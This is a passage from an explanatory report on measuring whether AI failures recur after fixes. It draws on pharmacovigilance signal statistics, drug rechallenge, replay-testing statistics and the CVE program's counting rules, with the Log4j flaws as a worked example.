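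The same team tested whether extra reports help because they contain information or just because there are more of them. EU law had recently made companies and national regulators submit non-serious reports too, and including these raised the number of flags by 5.5%. The researchers then replaced the non-serious reports with fake ones, made by shuffling which drug went with which event while keeping the number of reports for each drug and each event the same. This removed any real link between drug and event, but the number of flags still rose by 4.4%, and ten repeats of the shuffle gave consistent results. Most of the increase could therefore have come from volume alone. Similarly, an AI incident database that doubles in size should show more apparent patterns even if the new entries are noise.

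### How much warning a flag gives, and what it costs

A statistical flag is useful if it comes before somebody would have noticed the problem anyway. The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested this by running a screening rule backwards over old data. The rule required at least three reports and a PRR whose lower confidence limit was above 1. (By that test the three real reports of fainting would pass, with a lower limit of 1.001. They fail the ROR version at 0.99.)

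Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 side effects to the product information of 191 products, and 405 of these were important medical events. The screening rule would have flagged 217 of the 405 (54%) before the usual methods did, by an average of 2.45 years. It would have flagged another 79 later than the usual methods and missed the remaining 109 during the study period.

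Someone would have had to evaluate 1,561 flags, or 7.2 for each side effect caught early. That seems like little work for more than two years' warning, although the result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. The study shows when the statistics crossed the threshold, but a reviewer who opened the file that day, with perhaps three sparse reports in it, might not have been convinced. Nearly half of the important side effects were found late or missed, and the study concluded that screening should supplement the established methods, not replace them.

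In 2025, European Medicines Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals and sent only 33 of them, or 2.7%, to the EU's safety committee. About two-thirds of the 1,201 came from screening EudraVigilance, and the rest came mainly from the scientific literature. By the end of the year, staff had closed 894, were monitoring 99 and were still working on 175. The agency reports that the committee assessed 60 signals that year, including 27 from national regulators, and that 26 of the 60 led to changes in the information given to doctors and patients.

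### What a signal can't show

A signal is a reason to investigate. The World Health Organization's definition, quoted in CIOMS's *Practical Aspects of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (2010), refers to a "possible causal relationship" and says that a signal usually requires more than one report, depending on how serious the event is and how good the information is. CIOMS, an international body that brings together regulators and drug companies, says that statistics help people find signals but are not evidence of causation. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* points out that the patient's illness or another medicine may have caused the event. For example, someone taking a heart drug may faint because of their heart disease. A reviewer therefore has to read the cases, and will give more weight to one in which the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again.

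A signal is even less useful as a test of recurrence. The ratio compares one drug with all the others, but checking whether a fix worked requires comparing the same product before and after the fix. Suppose the maker of the heart drug changes the formula, the fainting stops, and none of the next 100 reports for the drug mention it. The database now has five reports of fainting among 200 for the drug, which gives a PRR of 2.5 and an ROR with a lower limit of 1.04. The drug still meets both the PRR cutoff of 2 and the agency's statistical test, even though all five fainting reports predate the change.

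The ratio can also rise because a different problem went away. Say 50 of the drug's 95 other reports concerned a rash, and a new coating on the tablet prevents the rash. Over the next period of the same length, the drug gets five reports of fainting and 45 of other problems. Patients faint as often as before, but fainting has gone from 5% to 10% of the reports, and the PRR has doubled to 10. Someone watching only the ratio would conclude that the new coating causes fainting.

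A failure that every product shares will not stand out. If fainting made up 5% of the reports for all drugs, the heart drug's PRR would be 1. Likewise, a chatbot that gave false legal citations would not stand out in a database where most other chatbots did so too.

Regulators do look for changes over time, but with much less confidence in their tools. An old side effect can suddenly become more common because of faulty manufacturing or a new pattern of abuse. A bad batch is probably the closest thing in medicine to a software update that breaks something. To spot such changes, the European Medicines Agency suggests comparing recent report counts with earlier ones or tracking the disproportionality ratio over time, but it acknowledges that researchers have done little to test how well either method works. As in the heart drug example, years of accumulated reports make the ratio slow to move.

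### Publicity and the missing denominator

Report counts rise for many reasons other than a drug becoming more dangerous. For example, a newspaper runs a frightening story, a company calls patients in a support programme and hears about their symptoms, or a vaccine's season begins. Regulators use the term "stimulated reporting" when an unusual event prompts people to report.

The damage depends on what the publicity was about. In the earlier example, three real reports of fainting among 98 fell just short of the agency's test. If a story about the heart drug makes people three times as likely to report any problem they have while taking it, the database will have nine reports of fainting among 294. The PRR is still 3.1, because both numbers tripled. But the lower limit of the ROR rises from 0.99 to 1.6, so the drug now passes easily, even though the publicity has added no evidence that it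 makes people faint.

If the story is specifically about fainting, the PRR becomes misleading. Nine reports of fainting and the same 95 others give a PRR of 8.7.

A fix often comes with this kind of publicity. A company announces a recall, newspapers describe the failure in detail, and people who would have ignored a similar event a month earlier now recognise and report it. If the fix halves the true failure rate while the coverage triples the chance that someone reports a failure, reports will rise by 50%. Someone judging by the number of reports would then conclude that an effective fix had made things worse. Report counts can also understate the failure rate, since people may stop reporting a problem once they assume the company already knows about it.

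To correct for publicity, regulators would need to know the exposure (here, how many people took the drug) and what share of the harm was reported. Spontaneous reports give neither figure. The heart drug's PRR of 5 shows only that fainting makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reported problems. The drug could still make people faint less often than a rival with a PRR of 1, if the rival causes more harm of every kind. Regulators can use sales figures to estimate exposure, but even with exact figures they have to guess how many cases went unreported.

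### Measuring whether a fix worked

Regulators mostly use methods other than signal statistics to check whether a fix worked. The usual fixes are risk minimisation measures, such as warnings, compulsory blood tests, limits on who may prescribe a drug, and smaller packs. Module XVI of the EU's good pharmacovigilance practices covers these measures and how to evaluate them. *GVP Updates*, a trade notice, dates the revised version to August 2024. Evaluators can check whether doctors received and understood a warning, whether they changed what they did, and whether fewer patients came to harm, but only the last check comes close to addressing recurrence.

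People who take an overdose of paracetamol often use whatever is in the house, so in September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. In *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths and liver transplant activity in England and Wales*, Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013) counted the deaths from paracetamol poisoning that coroners had recorded as suicide or as of undetermined intent. They projected forward the trend from 1993 until the law changed, then compared the projection with the deaths that followed.

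On average, there were 17 fewer deaths per quarter than the old trend predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 25. That is a fall of 43%, or about 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years. Deaths from other poisonings, and suicides in general, were also falling somewhat, but allowing for them made little difference to the estimate. A study of this kind can't exclude the possibility that something else changed in 1998 that affected only paracetamol deaths, though it is hard to think of a good candidate.

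Nobody in the study had to decide whether a later death was "the same failure" as an earlier one. The tablets were as poisonous as before, and the figures imply that more than 20 people a quarter still died. Under a strict rule for recurrence, the measure would have counted as a failure within weeks. Its fix effectiveness was 0.43, measured against the projected trend and not just the old rate.

Regulators revisit a safeguard when the evidence about a known risk changes. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells, so patients must have regular blood tests. In 2025 the EU's safety committee assessed a signal about a new aspect of this risk that might affect the precautions. The committee already knew that the harm still occurred, so it was asking whether the safeguards still suited the risk. The European Medicines Agency lists the outcome as new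 product information and a letter to health professionals.

England and Wales register every death, so publicity about the new paracetamol packs could not easily inflate the study's count, as it could have inflated a count of reports. For most AI failures, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own logs, provided that the company checks all of them, or a random sample, for the failure. If it checked only the conversations that users complained about, the count would again depend on what people chose to report.

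## Can repeating the original conditions prove that a failure is back?

Drug safety reviewers give extra weight to a reaction that came back when the patient took the drug again. Engineers can run a similar test on a repaired AI system by giving it the input that led to the original harm and checking whether it still fails. They can do this hundreds of times without hurting anyone. But the test can mislead in several of the same ways as the medical one, which doctors have studied for much longer.

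### Stopping the drug and starting it again

In a rechallenge, a doctor stops the drug, waits for the reaction to fade and then gives the drug again. If the reaction returns, coincidence is a poor explanation, because the patient's illness would have had to ease when the drug stopped and flare up when it resumed.

*Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) lists the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's WHO-UMC system as one of the two most widely used methods for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. An expert places each case in a category. The "certain" category requires plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery when the drug stops and, where necessary, a successful rechallenge, meaning that the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. The "probable" category doesn't require a rechallenge.

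The other is the Naranjo scale, which a group at the University of Toronto published in 1981. It replaces the expert's overall judgement with ten questions. LiverTox, a US government website about liver damage from drugs, lists the points for each answer, and "don't know" always scores zero. Suppose a patient on the imaginary heart drug faints, stops taking it and recovers. A nurse saw her faint, and her doctor has ruled out other causes.

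| Question | Yes | No | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the drug stopped? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the drug restarted? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did the drug reach toxic levels in the body? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
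| Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

A total of 9 or more makes the drug a definite cause, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one. This patient's 6 would rise to 8 if she fainted again on rechallenge and drop to 5 if she didn't. Both scores are still "probable", so a rechallenge wouldn't change her category. It matters more for cases near a cutoff. Without a rechallenge, a placebo, a measured drug level or a change of dose, a case can score at most 8, one point short of definite.

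A reviewer may also answer yes to the rechallenge question when nobody gave the patient the drug again, if doctors already know that the drug causes the reaction and giving it again would be unsafe or unethical. A score of 9 therefore doesn't prove that the reaction came back. Reviewers also don't always agree on the answers. LiverTox cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers scored 225 cases of suspected liver damage and agreed on only 45% of them.

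Doctors rarely attempt a rechallenge (giving the drug again) after a serious reaction, because a second reaction could kill the patient. They take the risk more often when the patient badly needs the drug, as can happen with checkpoint inhibitors, which free the immune system to attack cancer but sometimes lead it to attack healthy organs too. The ASCO Post's *Recurrence of Immune-Related Adverse Events After Checkpoint Inhibitor Rechallenge* describes an analysis of 24,079 such reactions in VigiBase, of which 6,123 involved a rechallenge. Only 452 of those rechallenges were informative enough to analyse. According to the NHS's *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Rechallenge After Immune-Related Adverse Events in Patients With Cancer*, the same reaction came back in 28.8% of the 452 (95% confidence interval 24.8% to 33.1%).

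Most of these patients took the drug again without the same reaction. Some of the first reactions may have had another cause, and doctors presumably avoided giving the drug again to patients with the worst ones. Still, a drug can harm a patient once and not the next time, so a rechallenge without a reaction is only weak evidence that the drug didn't cause the first one.

### When the reaction returns for the wrong reason

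A positive rechallenge can mislead too. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects that began within two weeks. Each participant received 12 bottles, one for each month. Four held statins, four held identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms daily from 0 to 100.

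The average score was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 16.3 on statins and 15.4 on placebo. Placebo therefore produced about 90% of the increase that statins did:

(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

The symptoms were real. 26 people stopped at least one statin month early because they couldn't bear them, but 23 did the same in a placebo month. Symptoms also eased as much after people stopped the placebo as after they stopped the statin. A similar British trial, *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*, also found that most patients' symptoms did not come from the statin.

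The Naranjo scale gives two points if symptoms start after the first tablet, one if they fade when the patient stops taking the tablets, and two if they return when the patient restarts. The total of five is enough to rate the symptoms a "probable" adverse drug reaction. Many people in the trial would have scored those five points on a placebo. If a placebo also brought the symptoms back, the scale would subtract only one point.

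Some of the first exposure can also remain when the second begins. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a case report from July 2026, describes a patient whose depression returned when doctors restarted the drug and raised the dose. The case scored 7, but the doctors had waited only two weeks before restarting. The body takes about a week to clear half of this drug, so about a quarter of the earlier exposure remained. The report therefore treats the rechallenge as supportive rather than confirmatory.

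### Replaying a recorded failure

Engineers can wipe an AI system cleaner than a doctor can a patient, but only if they know what to reset. To test a fix, they need to hold everything else about the original failure constant:

- **The model version.** A provider may change the model behind an unchanged product name. If the fix is itself a new model, this is the one item that should differ.
- **The system prompt**, meaning the standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of every conversation.
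- **The tools and what they returned.** If the imaginary shop's engineers replay the chat with the missing order date while the order-date tool is working, the chatbot will probably answer correctly.
- **The earlier conversation**, including anything the system had stored about the customer.
- **The sampling settings.** The main one is temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word the model picks.

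Results can vary even when the original conditions are repeated. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), researchers had an AI system grade the same 15 handwritten exam papers twice, a week apart. They kept the model, its effort setting, the marking guides and the opening instruction the same, and started a new session each time. No paper crossed a grade boundary, but about 4% of the multiple-choice items received a different mark. A repaired system may therefore pass a test it once failed for reasons unrelated to the repair.

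A good control is to run the recorded input through the old version as well. If the old version no longer fails either, the engineers haven't recreated the conditions, and they can't conclude anything from a clean result on the new one. If the old version fails in 90% of runs, three clean runs on the new one are strong evidence that the fix works, because a useless fix would produce them only once in 1,000 times. But if the old version fails in 1% of runs, a useless fix would still produce 50 clean runs in a row about 60% of the time.

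### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the failure survives the fix and appears in a share p of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, 50 runs reveal the failure 39% of the time and 300 runs reveal it 95% of the time.

Engineers usually don't know p, and want to know how large it could still be after n clean runs. A failure rate of p produces n clean runs with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

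(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if the failure's true rate were above 3/n, the chance of n clean results in a row would be less than 5%.

| Clean runs | Chance of catching a 1% failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% | useless |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% | 6% |
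| 300 | 95% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After one clean run, the engineers can rule out only failure rates above 95%. Even after 300 clean runs, the failure could still occur one time in 100, which is a lot for a product that handles thousands of such requests a day.

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent. At temperature 0, a model picks the most likely word at every step, so it tends to repeat itself. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) reworded its questions before asking them again, because the same wording produced the same answer at temperature 0. Three hundred such replays count as only one run. They may also miss a failure that appears only at the higher temperature customers use.

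*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how often single runs mislead. The study asked four small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, and compared older and newer versions from two model families, Llama and Qwen. For the Llama pair, it also included a single run of each version at temperature 0. Comparing these single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but the repeated runs showed no reliable change on 83 of them (25%). The single runs also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions on which performance had reliably changed.

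Ten runs per question is also a fairly small sample. Cacioli's method could detect a change in the Llama pair's success rate only if it was larger than about 17 percentage points, so it would not have detected a fix that cut a failure from 10% of runs to none.

### The same failure in different words

These bounds apply only to the input that the engineers replay. The imaginary shop could replay a February chat 300 times, one in which the customer used the word "refund", and get a correct answer every time. It could then rightly conclude that the failure rate for that chat is below about 1%, but a customer who asks to "send this back" would still get the wrong answer of 90 days.

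Repairs to real models can be just as narrow. In *RESCUE* (2026), researchers corrected reasoning errors by switching off a small part of a model's network, then tried the repair on reworded questions. For one kind of error in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the repair raised the score on the reworded questions from 28% to 42%. When the researchers located the repair again for the new wording, the score reached 95%. But for one kind of error in a Llama model, the original repair carried over almost completely, raising the score from 26% to 92%. Engineers therefore can't assume either way whether a repair will transfer to new wording.

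Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested both repetition and rewording in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. Each group came from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam is a bit like a replay of known, intermittent failures. The five best of the 18 models they tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Requiring consistent success across repeated runs and variants lowered the average to 85.8%. All five models reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer the questions but didn't do so every time.

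Some testers search for inputs that bring a failure back. If they find one, the failure can still happen, at least to people who go looking for it. But they choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so their success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter the failure. For the same reason, they can't apply the rule of three to a hundred unsuccessful attempts and claim that the failure rate in everyday use is at most 3%.

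### Do corrected failures return after updates?

A fix can pass every replay when a company installs it and stop working later, because each update may change the model's behaviour again. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested this by training a model against three risks in turn. A patch trained only against toxic output cut the measured toxic rate from about 99% to 43%. After the researchers also trained the model against the other two risks, the toxic rate rose to 85%, and a different way of combining the patches left it at 93%. The safety rate on the third risk had risen from 10% to 94%, so anyone who tested only the latest fix would have called the update a success.

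The same thing seems to happen between commercial releases. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 119 programming tasks to 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases in each family. They collected 100 programs per task from every model and ran each program against an input designed to trigger a specific security weakness. Newer models wrote more secure code overall. But eval injection, a weakness in which a program runs untrusted text as code, returned in Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs after almost disappearing from those of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

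That is evidence that good behaviour can disappear in an update, but not that a particular repair failed, because the study doesn't show that Google had ever tried to fix eval injection. Matching the weakness category isn't enough either, because a new mistake can look like an old one that survived. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than earlier ones on a weakness that lets an attacker exhaust a computer's resources. Santos de Moura and colleagues read the programs and found that the earlier models had used a plain text search, while the newest ones treated the user's search term as a pattern, which an attacker can make extremely slow to match.

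In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked at individual answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. In five pairs of small open models, the older version solved 43 to 125 problems from a standard programming test, and the newer version failed on 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu ran each model once per problem at temperature 0, so given Cacioli's results, some of these losses may be noise, and single runs may have missed others.

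A behaviour can disappear in one model version and return in a later one. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 3 always preserved one kind of test embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 always deleted it, and Haiku 4.5 always preserved it. A company that replayed a failure only when it installed the fix would miss changes like these, so it should keep the recorded input and rerun it after every update.

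### Who decides that the output is wrong?

After a replay, a person or a program has to judge whether the output counts as the old failure. The shop's engineers might write a program that searches the chatbot's replies for "90 days". It would flag the correct reply "we no longer offer 90 days" and miss the false reply "you have three months". A person could instead judge whether each reply would mislead a customer, but would have to decide whether "usually 30 days, sometimes longer" does. A strict judge and a lenient one can get different failure rates from the same 300 replies.

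Santos de Moura and colleagues ran two tests on every program, one for whether it worked and one for whether it resisted attack. For the newest flagship model in each family, between 13% and 28% of all the programs passed the first test but failed the second. If the researchers had run only the first test, they would have counted all of those programs as successes.

Engineers often use another AI model as the judge, and its standards can shift when its developer updates it. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted cases in which an older model had agreed with a human's judgement and a newer one didn't. The regression rate was only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash with one set of instructions, but another set produced much higher rates for nearly all the model families. If a company updates its judge between the original test and the replay,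 a failure may seem to appear or disappear even though the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

The judge may also be wrong. While preparing the tests for *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), researchers checked every editing task on which all the models had scored below 80%. Among other problems, they looked for correct edits that the scoring software had failed to recognise, and they repaired the software when they found one.

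Small error rates matter when the failure itself is rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of good replies will raise about three false alarms in 300 runs, even if the fix is perfect. A judge that misses 30% of bad replies makes the fix look better than it is. The engineers then see failures at only 0.7 times the true rate, so the upper bound after n apparently clean runs becomes

3 ÷ (0.7 × n)

For 300 runs, that is 1.4% instead of 1%. A person should read every flagged reply, and whoever scores the replies should see the old and new versions mixed and unlabeled. A scorer who knows which replies came from the repaired chatbot may find what they expect, just as the statin patients might have if they had known which tablets were real.

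### What a replay can establish

A replay is most informative when the engineers can switch the suspected cause on and off. For example, they replay the message from the April customer who asked whether she could "send this back and get my money" to the repaired chatbot. Its answer is 90 days at first, 30 when they add the current policy page to the input by hand, and 90 again when they remove the page. If this pattern holds over many runs, they have good evidence that the February failure mode also produced her bad advice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because giving a model the right answer could also mask an error that began somewhere else.

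The same test gives a different result for the customer with the missing order date. His chat already included the policy page, and the advice improves only when the engineers restore the date, which confirms that he ran into a different failure.

A successful replay doesn't show that anyone was harmed again. Suppose no customer had complained after the fix of 1 March, and an engineer had thought to type "send this back" herself. She would have proved that the failure mode still existed, but there would still be no recurrences, and she wouldn't know how often customers encounter the failure.

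When the failure doesn't reappear, the engineers need to check whether they recreated the original conditions. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, someone may have edited the policy page, or the tool that hit its limit may be working again. If the old version still fails on the recorded input and the new one passes 300 independent runs, the fix has probably worked for that input, or at least cut the failure rate to about 1% or less. If the old version is no longer available, the engineers can't tell whether the fix worked or they failed to reproduce the original conditions. They also can't replay the early April chat that the customer complained about in late May, because the shop had already deleted it.

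## When does cybersecurity give a returning flaw a new number?

An engineer who replays an old failure and sees it happen again has to decide whether to record it as the old problem or a new one. In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program has had written guidance on this choice since at least 2008. The program is an international effort that gives each publicly known security flaw its own number, so that companies, governments and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in a logging tool called Log4j.

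A CVE number identifies a flaw, not an attack. Attackers may exploit one numbered flaw millions of times and never exploit another. CVE numbers can therefore help show that a failure mode persisted after a fix, but not that anyone was harmed again.

Many organisations, known as numbering authorities, issue the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose version 4.2.0 took effect on 25 August 2026, give the authority with the most appropriate remit the first chance to number a flaw. That authority is often the company that makes the product. If that authority declines to number a publicly disclosed flaw, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body has to decide whether the flaw exists and, if so, direct another authority to number it. Anyone can dispute the result, but the company whose fix failed often decides first whether the failure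 gets its own number.

### One flaw or two?

The main test is whether two problems are "independently fixable". Under an earlier (2020) version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules*, a flaw meets the test if engineers could fix it without also fixing any other reported flaw, even if they choose not to fix it that way. If a program miscalculates the size of a piece of data and therefore writes past the end of its memory, correcting the calculation fixes both problems, so they share one number.

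Assigners used to group flaws by type. Suppose a web shop has two forms where an attacker can insert database commands, an attack called SQL injection. Under guidance from the CVE Program (2014), two such flaws in the same version of the product shared one number, even if each needed its own patch, unless people from different organisations had reported them. Today they would get two numbers whoever reported them, because engineers can patch each flaw separately.

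The proposal to drop flaw types came from HSSEDI, a research institute working for the US Department of Homeland Security. Its *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016) pointed out that people define a type by its cause, its impact or the method of attack, and that the security community had never agreed on which to use. Anyone who sorts AI incidents into types has the same problem. The institute also expected the new test to cut the time needed to assign a number by about 10%.

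A second test applies when the same flaw appears in several products. Products that share the faulty code share one number, but if different programmers made the same mistake independently, each product should get its own.

Assigners often can't tell, and the rules give them a default for each kind of doubt:

| What the assigner is unsure about | Default |
|---|---|
| Could engineers fix the two problems separately? | one number |
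| Do the two products share the faulty code? | a number for each product |
| Is there a safe way to use a shared function or specification? | a number for each known faulty product |
| Is this a vulnerability at all? | assign a number |

So doubt about fixes lowers the count, while doubt about code raises it. A plausible reason is that customers of two companies usually need two separate updates, whereas two bugs in one product often disappear in the same one. HSSEDI proposed both defaults mainly to save time. It estimated that without research into shared code, assigners would miss about six connections a year, and some flaws would end up with several numbers. Users would then spend time on flaws they had already dealt with. (The program's own staff had a rule of thumb of five minutes for tracking down each missing piece of information.)

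These defaults suit a register whose users need to know what to patch, but they are less suitable for research on recurrence. If two products share a faulty library but the assigner isn't sure they do, the second product may get its own number months after the first is fixed, making the same flaw look like a new failure.

### Merging, splitting and rejecting

An authority can correct the count later. If two numbers turn out to cover one flaw, it can merge them and must mark the redundant one as rejected, with an explanation. The rejected entry remains on record, so a researcher who downloads every number without checking its status will count it. The authority can also split a number that covers two flaws by assigning more numbers.

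The CVE Program's 2018 *Process to Correct Counting Issues* explains which number to keep when a flaw has two. Assigners first choose the number cited most often, using a search engine to estimate this. They break ties by choosing the number used by the most authoritative source, with the vendor ranked ahead of outside coordinators and researchers, then by age, and finally by choosing the smaller number. The surviving number may therefore be the later of the two, and its date may be a poor guide to when the flaw was first reported.

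The program's procedure deliberately keeps some duplicate numbers for the same flaw. In its example, one number covers a flaw in versions 1, 2 and 3 of a product, and another covers the same flaw in versions 3, 4 and 5. Assigners are to keep both numbers, remove version 3 from one of them and note that the two are related. A reader who sees only the version lists would wrongly conclude that one flaw affected versions 1 to 3 and a different one appeared in version 4.

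When it is unclear from the evidence whether two numbers cover the same flaw, the assigner may add a note that they "may be the same". Such a note is more useful than a forced choice, as long as people who count the entries read it.

### When the first fix didn't work

Suppose a company fixes a flaw and somebody finds that part of it is still there. Under the 2014 guidance, assigners gave the remainder a new number. They also gave a new number to a regression, which had a precise definition:

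1. The flaw appears in one version, such as 3.1.
2. A later version, such as 3.2, fixes it.
3. The flaw has a CVE number.
4. Exactly the same flaw reappears in a still later version, such as 3.4.

The second condition distinguishes a flaw that returned after a fix from one that was never fixed. If nobody had fixed version 3.2, finding the same flaw in 3.4 would only have added a version to the old entry. The rule is close to a strict standard for AI recurrence because it requires the same failure and proof that a fix was in place in between, though it doesn't require a new event.

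According to the CVE Program, the same flaw should get a second number because customers and their security tools would have linked the old one to version 3.1 and marked it as resolved after updating. The new number was meant as a "signal" that they had to install another patch. Its value as a record of failed fixes was a side effect.

The 2020 assignment rules didn't mention incomplete fixes, and two of them supported opposite answers about whether the remaining flaw needed a new number. One prohibited a new number for a flaw that already had one. The other prohibited a shared number for flaws that engineers could fix independently. Taken literally, the second rule covered every incomplete fix, because the engineers had fixed one part without the other.

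In May 2024 the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.0* settled the matter by allowing both. Rule 4.2.8, which has the same wording in the August 2026 version, says that an authority may treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability, and may use either a new number or an existing one. Authorities should explain how numbers and fixes are related when this would be useful. (The rule that reminds them of this, 4.2.9, refers them to rule 4.1.15, which doesn't exist in the current version. The advice is in 4.1.14.)

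The imaginary shop shows what this means for recurrence. Wrong advice about returns isn't a security flaw, so none of its failures would get a real CVE number, but the same logic can be applied to them:

| Later failure | Recurrence under the strict standard? | Number under CVE logic |
|---|---|---|
| "Send this back" | yes | old or new, as the shop chooses |
| Missing order date | no | new |
| Telephone assistant | no | old if it shares the faulty part, new if it doesn't or nobody is sure |

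The shop could choose to file the only true recurrence in the table under the old number. The missing order date had nothing to do with the fix, but it would certainly get a new number. A researcher who took new numbers as evidence of failed fixes could easily get both cases wrong.

The choice between a new number and the old one can greatly change the count of failed fixes. Suppose companies fix 1,000 flaws a year and 60 of the fixes are incomplete. If every authority gives the remaining flaw a new number, the register gains 1,060 entries that year, 60 of which record a failed fix. If half of the authorities start reusing the old numbers, it gains 1,030, of which 30 record a failed fix. The number of failed fixes appears to have halved, although just as many fixes failed. The total has fallen by less than 3%, so the change is easy to miss.

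The CVE Program doesn't apply new rules to existing entries. This is sensible because millions of documents and security tools would otherwise refer to numbers whose meaning had changed. But as a result, the list mixes entries from 2014, 2020 and 2026, each counted under the rules of its time. To measure a trend, a researcher has to recode the older entries or stay within one period. Even within the current period, each authority can follow its own practice.

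### Log4j counted three ways

Log4j records what a program does, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. If a message it was logging contained text in a special format, version 2 treated that text as an instruction to look something up and insert the answer. One kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java feature that can fetch things from other computers. An attacker could type a JNDI lookup into a website form. If the website logged the text, Log4j contacted the attacker's computer and could run whatever code it sent back.

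The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, gives the dates on which the numbers appeared. Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, describes the flaws and the updates:

- **10 December, CVE-2021-44228.** This is the flaw described above, with the maximum severity score of 10. Version 2.15.0 turned off lookups in messages by default and tried to limit JNDI to connections within the same computer.
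- **14 December, CVE-2021-45046.** The first fix was incomplete. In some configurations, an attacker could still get a lookup instruction into Log4j by another route. Version 2.16.0 removed lookups in messages altogether and turned JNDI off by default.
- **18 December, CVE-2021-45105.** A lookup that referred to itself could send Log4j round in circles until the program crashed. Version 2.17.0 stopped this.
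- **28 December, CVE-2021-44832.** Somebody who could already edit Log4j's configuration file could use JNDI to run code. Version 2.17.1 restricted this use of JNDI.

(A fifth number covers a related problem in the much older version 1.2.)

The number of failed fixes in Log4j depends on how the flaws are counted. If all four entries are one broad failure, in which Log4j handled lookups and JNDI unsafely, that failure persisted through three updates in a row. If each number is a separate flaw, there were four flaws and no failed fixes. Apache's own descriptions support a count of one failed fix, because the second entry is the part of the first flaw that the first update left unfixed, and the other two are different flaws.

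| Way of counting | Fixed flaws | Flaws that survived a fix | Persistence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad failure | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| One flaw per number | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| One flaw with an incomplete fix, plus two others | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The third count seems the best because it rests on what the engineers found wrong, but it is still debatable. Apache also writes that CVE-2021-44228 exposed two bugs, and that removing the JNDI lookup component fixes only one. The other lets users' text trigger lookups, which can crash the program by using up the memory it needs for nested tasks. CVE-2021-45105 causes the same kind of crash. If it belongs with the original flaw too, there are only two flaws, one of which persisted after a fix, and the rate is 50%.

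The second entry also shows the risk of comparing harms too early. Apache first announced CVE-2021-45046 as a way to crash a program, with a severity score of only 3.7. The original flaw let attackers run their own code, so anyone who required a similar harm would have ruled out a recurrence. Researchers then found that the second flaw also let attackers run their own code, and Apache raised its score to 9.0.

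One failed fix may not have received its own number. Another version of Apache's record lists 2.17.0, not 2.16.0, as the release that fixed CVE-2021-45046. If that version is right, 2.16.0 was also incomplete, and Apache kept the existing number for the remaining flaw. Apache also recommended several temporary workarounds, such as a setting that disabled lookups in messages, but later withdrew them because attackers could still get through. None of those failures has a separate entry.

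A new number had a clear advantage in this case, because an administrator who installed 2.15.0 on 10 December and marked CVE-2021-44228 as fixed needed to know that more work remained. But the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the run of additional flaws contributed to confusion and "patching fatigue" among people already working through weekends. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4j.

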